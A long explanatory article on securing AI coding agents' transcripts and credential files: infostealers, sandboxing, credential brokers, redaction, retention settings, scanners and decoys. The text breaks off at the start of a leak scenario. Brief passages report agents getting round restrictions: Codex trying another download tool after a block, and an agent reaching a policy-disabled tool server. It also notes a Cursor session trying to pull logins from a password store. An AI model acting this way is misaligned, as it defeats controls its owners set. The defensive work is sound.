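In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied a victim's entire OpenClaw workspace. According to eSecurity Planet's *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files*, the malware found it through a broad search for sensitive files and folder names such as `.openclaw`, without a module made for OpenClaw. The thief got the owner's past work along with the logins, as did the intruder in Addis Ababa who copied a developer's installation.

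Other malware arrived inside tools that developers had reason to trust. In April, a fake version of the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden appeared on npm. It stole AI tool configurations along with cloud and git credentials, according to Security Boulevard's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026). The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a package that sent Codex's `auth.json` to a server whose name resembled that of a well-known error-tracking service. The package was harmless for about its first month, so a developer who checked it before installing might have found nothing wrong.

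By August, agent files had become a standard target. GitGuardian (2026) analysed a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through more than 800 npm packages in about 15 hours. Its list of places to look for secrets had 469 entries, up from 189 in the published code of an earlier version. The additions include files belonging to Cursor, OpenClaw, Codex, OpenCode, Gemini and Hermes. SOCRadar's *Cracking Kynx* describes a program for rent with a module that copies data from eight AI coding tools, including the contents of Claude Code's data folder.

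The broadest figures come from Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, written for the security company Gen. Over three months, Gen's software detected Amatera and Remus, two programs that collect agent files, among tens of thousands of its Windows users. These detections show that criminals want the files, but they don't measure how many thefts succeeded, and Rubín doesn't report how many of those users had an agent installed.

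Rubín also points out that many such programs receive their list of targets over the internet. The operator can therefore add a new agent's folder without replacing the malware on machines already infected.

Encryption helps only if the malware can't get the key. Kynx, for example, decrypts the logins that the chat program Discord stores, using the same Windows function as Discord. Rubín still recommends keeping logins in the operating system's credential store rather than a plain file, but advises agent makers to store less.

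npm has closed one route. Since version 12, according to GitGuardian, it no longer runs preinstall scripts by default. But a package's ordinary code still runs when the developer uses the package.

### Other agents and copying services

Two agents running under one account can read each other's files as easily as a malicious package can. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, one agent wrote credentials to a shared file and another read them at startup. Instructions can also spread through shared files. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them take instructions from files in the workspace, seven without notifying the user.

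A backup program usually runs as the user or as an administrator, so mode 600 doesn't stop it from copying a file. The copy may then be stored where different access rules apply. A memory stick often can't store Unix modes, and in a synchronised folder, who can read the files depends on the cloud service's sharing settings. Git records whether a file is executable but not who may read it, so a committed private file gets default permissions when someone checks it out on another computer.

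The owner can exclude state directories from synchronisation and keep them only in an encrypted backup. Excluding them from backups as well is safer, but after a disk failure the user can't resume old sessions or check what the agent did in them.

A container normally can't see the computer's files, but a mount makes a folder on the computer appear inside it. Many containers run as an administrator by default, and with Docker's standard settings on Linux, that administrator can also bypass the permission modes of the mounted files. Mounting the home folder therefore gives such a container access to every agent's transcripts. According to brandonwise and sebslight's list of changes, the OpenClaw release that fixed the transcripts also blocked dangerous mounts in its sandbox settings.

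### Stronger separations

A developer can give the agent a dedicated account with a private home folder, where it works on its own copy of the project. The agent can't open the developer's files, and a malicious package that the developer installs can't open the agent's. The developer has to set up a second login for the model and for git, and move changes between the two copies.

This fails if the malware gains administrator rights. The August version of Shai-Hulud searches every user's files when it has those rights, so a developer who installs packages with `sudo` loses the protection. On Linux, an account that can control Docker normally has the equivalent of administrator rights, because it can start a container that mounts the whole disk, so the agent's account shouldn't have permission to control Docker.

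**Each task can run in its own container or virtual machine.** A container shares the core of the computer's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own and is harder to escape from. Docker says its product Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a small virtual machine containing only the project folder. Real credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent sees the placeholder `proxy-managed` instead. A separate program, a kind of credential broker, adds the real credentials to requests as they leave.

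Docker argues that the Nx script would have found nothing in such a virtual machine. That is true of the home folder, but the script could still find a `.env` file or saved approvals in the project folder. Docker also assumes that the developer installs packages inside the virtual machine. If they run `npm install` on the laptop itself, the script can still search the laptop.

Even a good sandbox doesn't protect a credential that the agent can use inside it. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports a flaw in a toolkit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents' code in isolated environments. The toolkit checked package names for five dangerous characters, then put them into a shell command. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, added a line break and a second command to a package name, and the shell ran both lines. If the customer had given the environment an AWS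 role, the second command could fetch the role's temporary credentials.

AWS fixed this, Garcia found a way around the fix, and AWS fixed it again in July 2026. The commands ran only inside the sandbox, so the possible damage depended on the role's permissions.

Separate machines use memory and take time to set up, and tools the developer expects may be missing. Deleting a machine also deletes its transcripts. This protects the secrets in them, but anyone who needs a record of the work has to save it first.

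**One directory for each agent and client.** A freelancer who works for a bank and a shop can keep the two projects in separate folders, but Claude Code stores the transcripts of both in `~/.claude` by default. Setting `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` for Claude Code or `CODEX_HOME` for Codex moves the tool's state directory, so each client can have its own. This takes little effort and makes it easy to delete everything about one client when the job ends. If both agents run under the same user account, though, it only prevents accidents, because the shop's agent can still open the bank's folder.

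**Narrow mounts.** The container should get the one folder it needs, and read-only access wherever it doesn't have to write:

```
docker run --rm -it \
  -v /home/dev/shop:/work \
  -v /home/dev/style-guide:/guide:ro \
  agent-image
```

Here the agent can change the shop's code but can only read the style guide (`ro` means read-only). The rest of the home folder isn't mounted. If the task later needs another folder, the developer has to stop and restart the container. A developer in a hurry may then mount the whole home folder to avoid another restart.

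In a **deliberate handover**, a person or a script copies selected files from one agent's results into a folder that a second agent can read but not change. For example, the second agent might get the report `deploy-failure.md` but not the transcript behind it, so it misses any useful detail that the first agent left out of the report. If the report quotes a password, the second agent gets that too, so somebody has to read the report before it is copied.

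This table shows which readers each method of separation keeps out of an agent's files. The malware column covers only malware that runs directly on the developer's computer, outside any container.

| Separation | Another user | Malware under the developer's account | Another agent | Copying service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes 600 and 700 | Yes | No | Not under the same account | Not if it runs as the user or an administrator |
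| Dedicated account | Yes, if its folders are private | Yes, unless it gains administrator rights | Yes, if each agent has its own account | Stops the developer's own synchronisation program, but not a backup of the whole machine |
| Container or virtual machine for each task | Not from mounted folders, which need private modes | Not from mounted folders | Yes, unless both mount the same folder | Not from mounted folders |
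| One directory for each agent and client | No | No | Prevents accidents only | No, but makes exclusions easier |
| Narrow mounts | No | No | Yes, from folders it doesn't mount | Limits what a container gets, but doesn't affect backups |
| Deliberate handover | No | No | Yes, except for the chosen files, if another barrier separates the agents | No |

On a server with many users, the first step is to run `chmod 700 ~`, which closes the whole home folder to other ordinary users. On a laptop with one user, that command does little, and malicious packages are the greater danger. The developer gains more by running the agent and everything it installs in a virtual machine that contains only one project.

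## Storing less and for a shorter time

Permissions, containers and separate accounts keep people away from an agent's files. When one of these barriers fails, the harm depends on what the files contain. There are four ways to reduce it, which the invented shop's database password, `maple-4471`, can illustrate:

| Method | What the transcript contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the agent the password | A request without the password | Somebody who controls the agent can misuse its access |
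| Remove the password before writing | A placeholder | The filter misses a password it doesn't recognise |
| Make the password expire | A password that soon stops working | A thief uses it before then |
| Delete the file | Nothing, after the deletion | Somebody has already copied the file |

An owner can combine all four. Only deletion also removes the findings and the map of reached systems.

### How a credential broker works

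A credential broker holds the real key and uses it for the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts a broker next to each agent's container. Suppose the shop's agent has to check a deployment at a hosting company that requires the key `sk-test-4471`. With a broker of this kind, it would work as follows:

1. The owner stores the key in the broker and allows its use only with the hosting company.
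2. The agent sends its request to the broker's address on the same machine, without a key.
3. The broker checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made recently.
4. It adds the key and forwards the request to the hosting company.
5. It returns the company's answer to the agent.

The transcript then contains something like this:

```
$ curl http://localhost:8443/deployments/latest
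{"project": "shop", "server": "web-3", "state": "failed"}
```

A thief who reads the transcript doesn't get the key, but does learn that the shop has a server called web-3 and that a deployment failed. The key could still reach the transcript if the hosting company's answer repeated it, so it's worth having the broker check answers too.

A broker helps only if the agent can't find the same key elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* reports that, before its broker was introduced, credentials had been found in shell start-up files, `.env` files and settings files that every account could read. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls. The secrets are kept only on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has none to use. As in the vault that Niu and colleagues suggest, the agent writes only a placeholder, which the gateway fills in once it has authorised the call.

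*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that handles both web requests and SSH actions (commands on another machine) for the agent. The paper also sets out a plan for testing the broker against hidden instructions and misuse, but the plan doesn't show that the broker would pass.

An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the broker, but only until the agent stops. This is much better for the owner than having the key stolen.

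### A hardware key for each agent

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving agents something like a passkey, which is a login based on a private key that stays in a person's phone or computer. The website sends a random value, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature, so the website never receives a secret that a thief could reuse. An ordinary passkey needs a person to confirm each login, which doesn't suit an agent working alone.

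In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a different key for each agent and service and keeps it in the computer's security hardware. It works like this:

1. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use and when this permission ends.
2. When the agent wants to act, the harness asks the authenticator for a signature. The harness takes the service's address from the actual network connection, so hidden instructions can't trick the model into obtaining a signature for another site.
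3. The authenticator checks the mandate. For a risky action, such as publishing a package, it also asks the person to approve that one action on their own device.
4. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only together with the hardware key.

A thief who found such a token in a transcript couldn't use it from another computer. Many services don't support the design and would need an ordinary broker. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a common system for issuing limited tokens.

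Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malware might pose as the agent. An administrator can defeat the check entirely, and people may approve requests on their phones without reading them. Ganesan thinks the design would have blocked the Nx attack, because the disk would have held no credentials. This seems too optimistic, since the Nx script also searched for `.env` files and cryptocurrency wallets, which an authenticator for agents wouldn't remove.

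In their November 2026 survey, Jha and colleagues still list brokered credentials and control over agents' output as open research problems. Secret scanners usually check stored files, but an agent may leak a secret through output that nobody saves in a form a scanner can read. Claude Code saves its output, so a scanner could search the transcripts, but only after the secret has reached the disk and the model's provider. Jha and colleagues also found no benchmark that measures how often secrets leak in realistic development work. Without one, it's hard to compare brokers or tell how much any of them helps.

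### SlotGuard

A broker doesn't help with a password that the agent comes across by accident. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe an example from a check of agents' session logs. An agent had run `ps`, which lists the programs running on a machine, and one line showed the full command behind an experiment. The relevant part looked like this:

```
AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-<the real key>}"
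```

In a Unix shell, this means "use the variable if it has a value, and otherwise use this key". Somebody had written the real key into the command as a fallback. A scanner that looks for the pattern `api_key=value` can easily miss a key written this way.

SlotGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the model's provider and replaces private text before it leaves the computer. It works in both directions:

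1. Rules search each prompt and tool output for credentials, file paths, hostnames, email addresses and similar details. A small model on the same computer can also suggest sensitive names.
2. SlotGuard replaces a credential with an invented one in the same format. For example, `maple-4471` might become `tqvne-8306`. It shortens paths but keeps their shape, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`.
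3. It records each pair of real and replacement values in a table on the user's computer.
4. The model writes its next command with the replacements.
5. SlotGuard looks them up, restores the real values and lets the command run. It treats an invented credential that isn't in the table as ordinary text.

Xia and Park tested this on 200 artificial sessions containing 852 planted credentials. Some were in plain view, while others were inside longer strings, in altered form, in several pieces or repeated later in the conversation. The researchers compared SlotGuard with labelled placeholders, based on the rules of an open-source tool called VibeGuard, and with a reduced version of SlotGuard that didn't link related pieces of text:

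| Method | Sessions with a leak | Credentials leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled placeholders | 100% | 23.5% |
| Invented values, without the links | 100% | 23.5% |
| Full SlotGuard | 0% | 0% |

The two simpler methods leaked all 200 credentials that appeared in pieces. Since 200 is 23.5% of 852, these methods must have hidden all the other credentials. SlotGuard's advantage in this test therefore came entirely from split credentials, so how much it matters in practice depends on how common those are.

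The bigger difference was in how well the agents could still work. On 200 tasks, these are the percentages that each model completed. "Plain redaction" replaces a value with a general word such as `PATH` or `API_KEY`:

| What the model sees | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| SlotGuard's replacements | 89.5% | 98% | 100% | 93.5% |
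| Labelled placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| Plain redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A model that sees only `PATH` can't write a valid command for a particular file. People will soon turn off a filter that makes their agent fail 97% of its tasks, so a weaker filter they leave on could protect them better. The rules are fast enough to use, taking about 14 millionths of a second per turn, while the optional local model takes about 0.7 seconds. On 30 test filenames, the rules alone found 40% of the sensitive ones, and adding the model found them all.

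SlotGuard can't recognise a secret that both the rules and the local model miss. It links repeated mentions through keywords and patterns, so it may miss paraphrases of a secret or indirect references to it. It handled 23 of 24 awkward inputs correctly but missed the path of an administrator's private key, `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`. Xia and Park planted all the credentials themselves, and results on real transcripts would probably be worse. They also didn't test whether a determined attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

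SlotGuard also protects only the copy sent to the model's provider, and assumes that the files on the user's computer are safe. To protect those files too, the agent program would have to save the rewritten text to disk. The table of real values would then need its own protection, because it lists the user's secrets in one place. Deleting the table at the end of each session would be safest, but a resumed session couldn't restore the old values.

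### Redaction and the map

Most redaction tools look only for credentials, so they leave in place the map of systems the agent reaches, including the invented wholesaler's five lines. SlotGuard also replaces hostnames and paths. In another test, with 9,229 file paths, it hid all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive. But one of the wholesaler's lines might then read "Suppliers upload their stock lists to [HOST_1]", and another might record that [HOST_1] connects to the orders database. The agent needs each host to have the same replacement throughout to do its work, so the redacted lines still show the route from the suppliers' uploads to the database. A thief would still have to find out which machine [HOST_1] is, which gives some protection against an outsider but less against somebody who can already look around the network.

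### Credentials that expire

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts fixed credentials with tokens that expire automatically, and notes that agent software still lacks standard practices for handling either. The benefit of a short life is easy to calculate:

```
end of use      = time of issue + lifetime
                  (or earlier, if the owner cancels the credential)
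exposure window = end of use - time of leak
                  (zero if the leak comes after the end)
```

Here are four examples, all for credentials issued at 09:00 on a Monday:

| Credential | Leak | End of use | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts one hour | Monday 09:40 | Monday 10:00 | 20 minutes |
| Lasts one hour | Monday 14:00 | Monday 10:00 | None |
| Lasts 12 hours | Monday 09:40 | Monday 21:00 | 11 hours 20 minutes |
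| No expiry, changed after a week | Monday 09:40 | Next Monday 09:40 | 7 days |

Short token lifetimes work particularly well for old transcripts. Suppose an agent records a one-hour token as soon as it is issued, and the transcript stays on disk for 30 days, or 720 hours. If a thief copies the transcript at a random moment in that period, the chance that the token still works is 1 in 720. For a 12-hour token, it is 1 in 60.

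Short-lived credentials work less well when the leak happens during the task. The AWS credential that OpenAI's agents left in a public repository, for example, was usable there for at least half of its life. Malware on the agent's machine may read a token seconds after it is issued, and a few minutes can be enough to copy a database or create an account that doesn't expire. If the same file contains a refresh token, the thief may also be able to renew access.

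The agent shouldn't hold the login for the service that issues its short-lived credentials. Jha and colleagues recommend a separate service that gives the agent a new credential for each operation. For the shop's database, each credential could be for an account that can only test connections and expires after ten minutes.

### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest means the disk stores files in scrambled form, which a computer can read only with a key. Someone who steals a switched-off laptop with an encrypted disk can't read the transcripts without the owner's password or another way to unlock the disk.

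Disk encryption does not protect a file that strangers can download. Once the owner has logged in, the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. If a web server has permission to open `deploy-failure.md`, it receives the readable text and sends it to the visitor. Cloud storage providers likewise decrypt a file for anyone the bucket's rules allow to read it.

Encrypting a file separately, with a key that isn't on the same machine, gives more protection. A web server would then send the encrypted version, which the visitor couldn't read. This works well for archiving old transcripts, but it's inconvenient for current ones because the agent program has to read and add to them.

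### How long agent programs keep transcripts

Deletion is the simplest of the four methods, but the defaults differ. The table compares Claude Code with the settings in OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration for Codex, and Google's *Session management*, which covers Gemini CLI. It describes their documentation as of late 2026:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
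| Automatic deletion of transcripts | After 30 days | No age limit in the sample configuration | After 30 days |
| Main setting | `cleanupPeriodDays` | `history.persistence` and `history.max_bytes` | `general.sessionRetention.maxAge` |
| Other files deleted with the transcript | The session's scratchpad | None listed | Plans, task lists, tool outputs and activity logs |

In Claude Code, the shortest period is one day, and a value of 0 produces an error. To save no transcripts or prompt history at all, users can set the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY`. The 30-day limit has several exceptions, according to Anthropic:

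- Sessions that the user started or last continued in the Claude Desktop or Cowork apps normally stay at any age, unless the user sets `desktopSessionCleanupPeriodDays`.
- The clean-up pauses if Claude Code can't work out the retention period, for example because of an unreadable settings file.
- A heap snapshot, which a user creates with `/heapdump` to investigate a fault, contains the whole conversation and any credentials the program held. Neither the routine clean-up nor the `claude purge` command deletes it.

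OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* says that `history.persistence` controls whether Codex saves transcripts to `history.jsonl`, and `history.max_bytes` limits that file's size. Neither entry mentions the `sessions/` folder, so a user who turns history off should check whether new files still appear there.

Codex can also archive a session, but this isn't a way to remove secrets. As Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*, explains, archiving keeps the full transcript, and users who want it gone can delete the file by hand. Vaughan suggests a command that finds files ending in `.jsonl`. Codex compresses older transcripts, however, and their names end in `.jsonl.zst`, so that command would miss them. This version lists both kinds:

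```
find ~/.codex/sessions -name "*.jsonl*" -mtime +30
```

The command shows files more than 30 days old, and adding `-delete` at the end removes them. Archived sessions are in a separate folder, `archived_sessions/`. Codex's index may also keep a deleted session's details for a while, including a title that, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session History* (2026), comes from the user's first message.

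Deleting local files doesn't affect the provider's copy. Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days, and keeps consumers' data for five years if they let Anthropic use it to improve models. Some businesses have an agreement under which Anthropic keeps nothing. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required these businesses to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use the company's most capable models.

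### Delete transcripts or keep them?

If an agent deletes customer records in March and nobody notices until May, the transcript that would explain the mistake may have disappeared in April. Investigators may also need old logs after a break-in. OALABS could date the theft of a developer's Claude installation only because old session logs had survived.

Some attacks also can't be detected from a single session, which is the reason Anthropic gives for the 30-day rule on its own servers. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until a version gets past the model's safeguards, and a spying campaign may show up only when someone compares many requests. The same argument applies to a company that wants to check its agents' work.

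Many developers want to keep transcripts for their own use. Willison (2025), a programmer with 379 megabytes of them, called Claude Code's deletion of transcripts after 30 days a "nasty default" and recommended setting the period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* reports that other users lost their history without knowing about the setting. Vaughan recommends treating Codex's sessions folder as "institutional memory", but also advises pruning old sessions aggressively.

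The best argument for deletion is that nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. Every other method depends on something working, such as a filter recognising a password or a folder staying private. Deletion also removes the findings and the map, which can stay accurate for years. Most developers have little use for last year's transcript about a failing test, but an intruder might learn a lot from it. *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, argues for deletion because a single coding session may contain sensitive information and "archiving is not deletion".

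On an ordinary laptop, Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days, which is too short for an investigation that starts in the second month but long enough for malware to copy them all. Willison's setting keeps them long enough for such an investigation, but also lets malware steal more of them. The agent can usually change its own transcripts as well, which makes them weaker evidence.

### A store the agent can add to but not read

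A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping two copies for different purposes. The copy on the laptop lets the developer resume recent work, so a week may be long enough. The copy for investigations goes to a restricted store, which could work like this:

1. A separate program sends each record to the store soon after the agent's action. Its login can add records but can't list, read, change or delete them.
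2. The store keeps every version, so a later upload can't replace an earlier record.
3. A few investigators can read the records with their own logins, and the store logs each time they do.
4. The store deletes records after a fixed period, such as a year, unless an investigation needs them.

The upload-only role for the shop's bucket is a simple example of the login in step 1. In *Codex CLI Session Archiving*, Vaughan (2026) suggests copying archived Codex sessions to Amazon S3 on a schedule, but an agent or intruder could alter a transcript before the next copy. Codex can instead stream events to an outside collector. OpenAI leaves this off by default and removes the user's prompts unless the user chooses to include them. Anyone who can edit Codex's settings could turn the stream off, so the store should raise an alarm when records stop arriving.

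Anthropic applies similar rules to the data it keeps for its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change.

A company may not need to store everything the agent saw. The authenticator in Ganesan's design writes a short record each time it approves or refuses an action, listing the agent, the person responsible, the target and the outcome. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. These records would contain far fewer secrets than a transcript. They would show that an agent had deleted a table but not what it had read first, and they wouldn't reliably cover actions that need no login, such as editing a local file.

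A central store also holds the maps and findings of every developer in the company, so a break-in there could do more harm than the theft of one laptop. Removing credentials before upload and giving each team a separate store both reduce the damage. If the company can't protect the store better than its laptops, it should keep only the short action records and let the transcripts expire.

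## Detecting an exposure and responding to it

Retention rules work only on files that somebody knows about. A company with a few hundred laptops may not know which agents run on them, so it has to start with an inventory.

### Finding the files

Blacklight includes rules for defenders as well as tools for testers. Kramer wrote its inventory queries for osquery, an open-source program that lets administrators search many computers as if they were one database. The queries look for known agent files and return each one's owner, permissions, size and date of last change, without opening it. On a single Linux machine, a rougher search needs one command:

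```
sudo find /home /srv /var/www -type d \
  \( -name .claude -o -name .codex -o -name .openclaw \) -prune -print
```

A match under `/var/www` is the most urgent, because a web server may be sending that folder to strangers.

Searches for known names miss agents that nobody has catalogued. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a Windows detector that recognises 39 AI tools. A home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, with no installer and no standard folder. The detector also misses tool server settings inside project folders and agents in WSL 2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Agents in the cloud leave nothing on the laptop.

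The company also has to look for copies that have already left its machines:

| Where | How to look | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Its websites | From outside the network, request `/.claude/settings.local.json`, `/.codex/auth.json` and similar paths | Files whose names nobody guesses |
| Its buckets | List every file name, including old versions, and search for `.claude/` and `.jsonl` | Buckets that belong to somebody else, whose names an upgrade does not recover |
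| Its npm packages | Download each version, for example with `npm pack shop-tools@1.4.0`, and list the contents with `tar -tzf` | Versions the owner has withdrawn but others still have |
| Its repositories | Run `git log --all --oneline -- '*.claude/*'` in each one | Other people's forks |
| Employees' own repositories | GitHub's public monitoring | Files that contain no recognisable secret |

Testing the website can reveal exposed credentials that a repository scan misses. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) examined about 2,000 of one organisation's web applications and related assets, and found 113 applications that sent credentials to visitors' browsers. In the two cases it describes in detail, the credentials were added during the build or deployment, after the repository scan had finished.

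The last row of the table covers a new feature. Since July 2026, some paying companies can have all public repositories on GitHub monitored for secrets their staff have leaked, according to GitHub's *Public monitoring for secret scanning*. The feature links a secret to a company if the account of the person who leaked it belongs to the company or their email address uses its domain, even if the address isn't public (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub Secret Scanning Public Monitoring for Enterprises* (Akhigbe, 2026) recommends the feature but points out that it can't detect secrets that thieves send to their own servers, and that GitHub doesn't list build logs among the places it scans. It also would have missed most of the screenshots that agents published from personal accounts, because it looks for secrets in text.

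Responders also need to search chat and ticketing systems, because people paste agents' reports into them. GitGuardian found that about 28% of incidents come only from such tools, not from code.

### What secret scanners match and miss

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Why does GitHub not detect secrets in my repository* explains the two main ways to detect secrets. GitHub's scanner looks for values in a known format, such as a GitHub token. Other tools look for a value next to a name such as `password`. Many scanners also flag long random-looking strings, which catches some secrets in unknown formats but also a lot of harmless text.

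The characters around a secret can determine whether a scanner detects it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested scanners on generated credentials placed in different lines of code. Gitleaks 8.21.2, an older version, missed six of the nine credential types it normally detects when a comma, a closing bracket or an `&` came directly after the credential. It found an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`. Later versions may behave differently. These characters didn't affect TruffleHog, but it detected an Amazon key only when the matching secret was also present. GitHub's secret scanning has a similar limit, as it detects such a pair only when both halves are in the same file (GitHub, *Secret scanning detection scope*). GitHub's push protection, which blocks secrets before they become public, also skips public pushes larger than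 50 megabytes, and a folder of old transcripts can easily exceed that.

Measured detection rates vary widely with the material and the scanner's rules:

| Material | Scanner | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 194 credentials that websites had sent to browsers | TruffleHog, with six extra rules | 36.6% |
| A subset of 129 of those credentials | TruffleHog, without the extra rules | 7.0% (49.6% with them) |
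| 968 secrets and personal details in text read from screenshots | Gitleaks | 17.9% |

The first two rows come from *Secrets That Survive Everything*. Apart from SecretSifter, a tool by the paper's first author, none of the nine scanners found any of the 37 encrypted settings or the three plain passwords. SecretSifter did much better overall, but the paper's figures for it conflict. The stated total is 151 credentials found, while the breakdown by type adds up to 189. The paper attributes the difference to credentials with two labels, but the number of credentials of each type in the test adds up to exactly the total of 194, which leaves no room for duplicates.

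The third row is from *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), which planted 1,560 values in 480 artificial screens and used text recognition to read them. The software garbled 592 of the values before they reached any scanner, so Gitleaks caught only 11% of what was on the screens. The comparison is harsh, though, because many values were personal details, which Gitleaks doesn't scan for.

Some agent files are also hard to scan because of their formats. Cursor and OpenClaw keep conversations in databases, and Codex compresses older transcripts, so a scanner that reads only plain text may skip them. No scanner can search an encrypted archive without the key. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents' work, states that its own scanner can miss private keys, login tokens, passwords and connection strings. An agent that debugs servers may record all of these. Chen and colleagues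 write that existing detectors don't cover credentials in a skill's written instructions or in output that goes to the model.

A map with no secret in it passes every test above. *Secrets That Survive Everything* reports that the websites sent out 249 account and system identifiers alongside the credentials. The eight other scanners correctly ignored these identifiers, since they aren't secret, but a thief needs them to use a stolen Azure password. In 63 of the 86 applications that exposed an Azure secret, the same files contained all the necessary identifiers.

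A company can search for its own map, because it knows what its systems are called. For the invented shop and wholesaler, this command lists files that mention their machines:

```
grep -rlE 'db\.internal|orders-db|build-[0-9]+' folder-to-publish/
```

Nearly every transcript on a developer's laptop would match, so the search is more useful on a folder that is about to leave the company or has already left.

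### Watching who reads the files

An inventory can show that a file was readable, but not whether anybody read it. Blacklight's rules cover this too, and Kramer explains what each operating system can report:

| System | What the monitoring shows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Reads as well as changes, in large numbers | osquery with `file_accesses` switched on |
| macOS | Normally only changes; more detail about which program touched a file with extra setup | For the detail, a specially signed osquery and access to the full disk |
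| Windows | Reads, as Security Event 4663 | File auditing switched on, and audit rules on each important folder |

The agent program, backup programs and virus scanners read an agent's working directory all day. If every read triggered an alert, the security team would soon start ignoring alerts.

A better rule is to raise an alarm only when an unexpected program opens a sensitive file, for example when `node` reads Codex's `auth.json`. But agents start many other programs, including `node`, so the rule also has to depend on what started the program reading the file. Even then it can miss an attack like the one on Nx, in which malware started the victim's own agent and told it to search for sensitive files.

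Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Over one week in June 2026, its Windows software blocked actions by AI agents, and credential access accounted for 56.2% of the rule hits, counted per machine. In one case, Claude Code was controlling a web browser through a popular add-on, which decrypted the browser's stored data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but thieves also decrypt this data. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos' software blocked that, Codex tried another such tool. Sophos doesn't say how many machines were involved, and its rules cover much more than agent files. Not all alerts are trivial, though. Elastic describes a Cursor session that tried to extract logins for tool servers from a Mac's password store.

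Kramer also suggests collecting the activity records that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to business customers. The providers keep these records on their own systems, so an intruder on the laptop can't erase them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential avoids much of this noise because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends putting decoys among the secrets and settings that an intruder would search. A typical decoy is an Amazon key that grants no access but alerts its owner when somebody tries it. Grafana Labs had planted such a key before an attacker broke in. When the attacker tested it, the company received an alert immediately and contained the intrusion within minutes.

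An agent may set off the alarm on a decoy login by accident. Suppose a developer asks why last night's backup didn't reach Amazon. The agent looks through the stored cloud logins, finds the decoy, named `backup-admin`, and tests whether it works. The security team can't tell from the alarm alone whether a helpful agent or a thief used the login.

Thinkst (2026), which makes decoys, demonstrated something similar with a fake tool server. Company policy had turned off tool servers in the code editor, but the agent read the server's address from `mcp.json` and contacted it with ordinary web commands. This alarm is useful even when no thief is involved, because it shows that the agent got around a restriction.

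Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client* (2026) says that a company's approved agents will eventually trip a decoy. Tracebit sells a service that steers approved agents away from decoys and labels alerts by whether the company had approved the agent. The label helps sort alerts, but an alert from an approved agent still needs investigating because malware can use that agent. Tracebit also reports that hinting at decoys reduced an AI attacker's rate of full compromise from 20% to 3% in its own tests, but doesn't say there how many tests it ran.

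Telling the agent to leave the decoy alone would prevent accidents, but an intruder can read the same instruction. The owner can instead put the decoy where the agent seldom looks, such as in an old transcript from a finished project. Someone searching stolen transcripts for keys would still find it. Claude Code would delete the file in its routine clean-up, so the owner has to replace it from time to time.

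Decoys work only where someone has planted them, and they miss an attacker who reads about the system's layout but never tries a decoy credential. *Honeypots for AI Agents* also warns that decoys can cause false alarms on machines that several developers share.

### One leak, hour by hour

At 16:00 on a Monday, the invented shop's developer starts a Python file server in the project folder on a rented machine, downloads a report and forgets to stop the server. The folder contains the saved approval with the hosting key `sk-test-4471`, the report with the database password `maple-4471`, and a transcript copied there for a bug report. The transcript includes an administrator's key for the shop's Amazon account and a login for a supplier's stock server. It also records that anyone can reset a customer's password on the shop's test site.

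At 09:00 on Tuesday, the shop's daily outside test manages to download the settings file.

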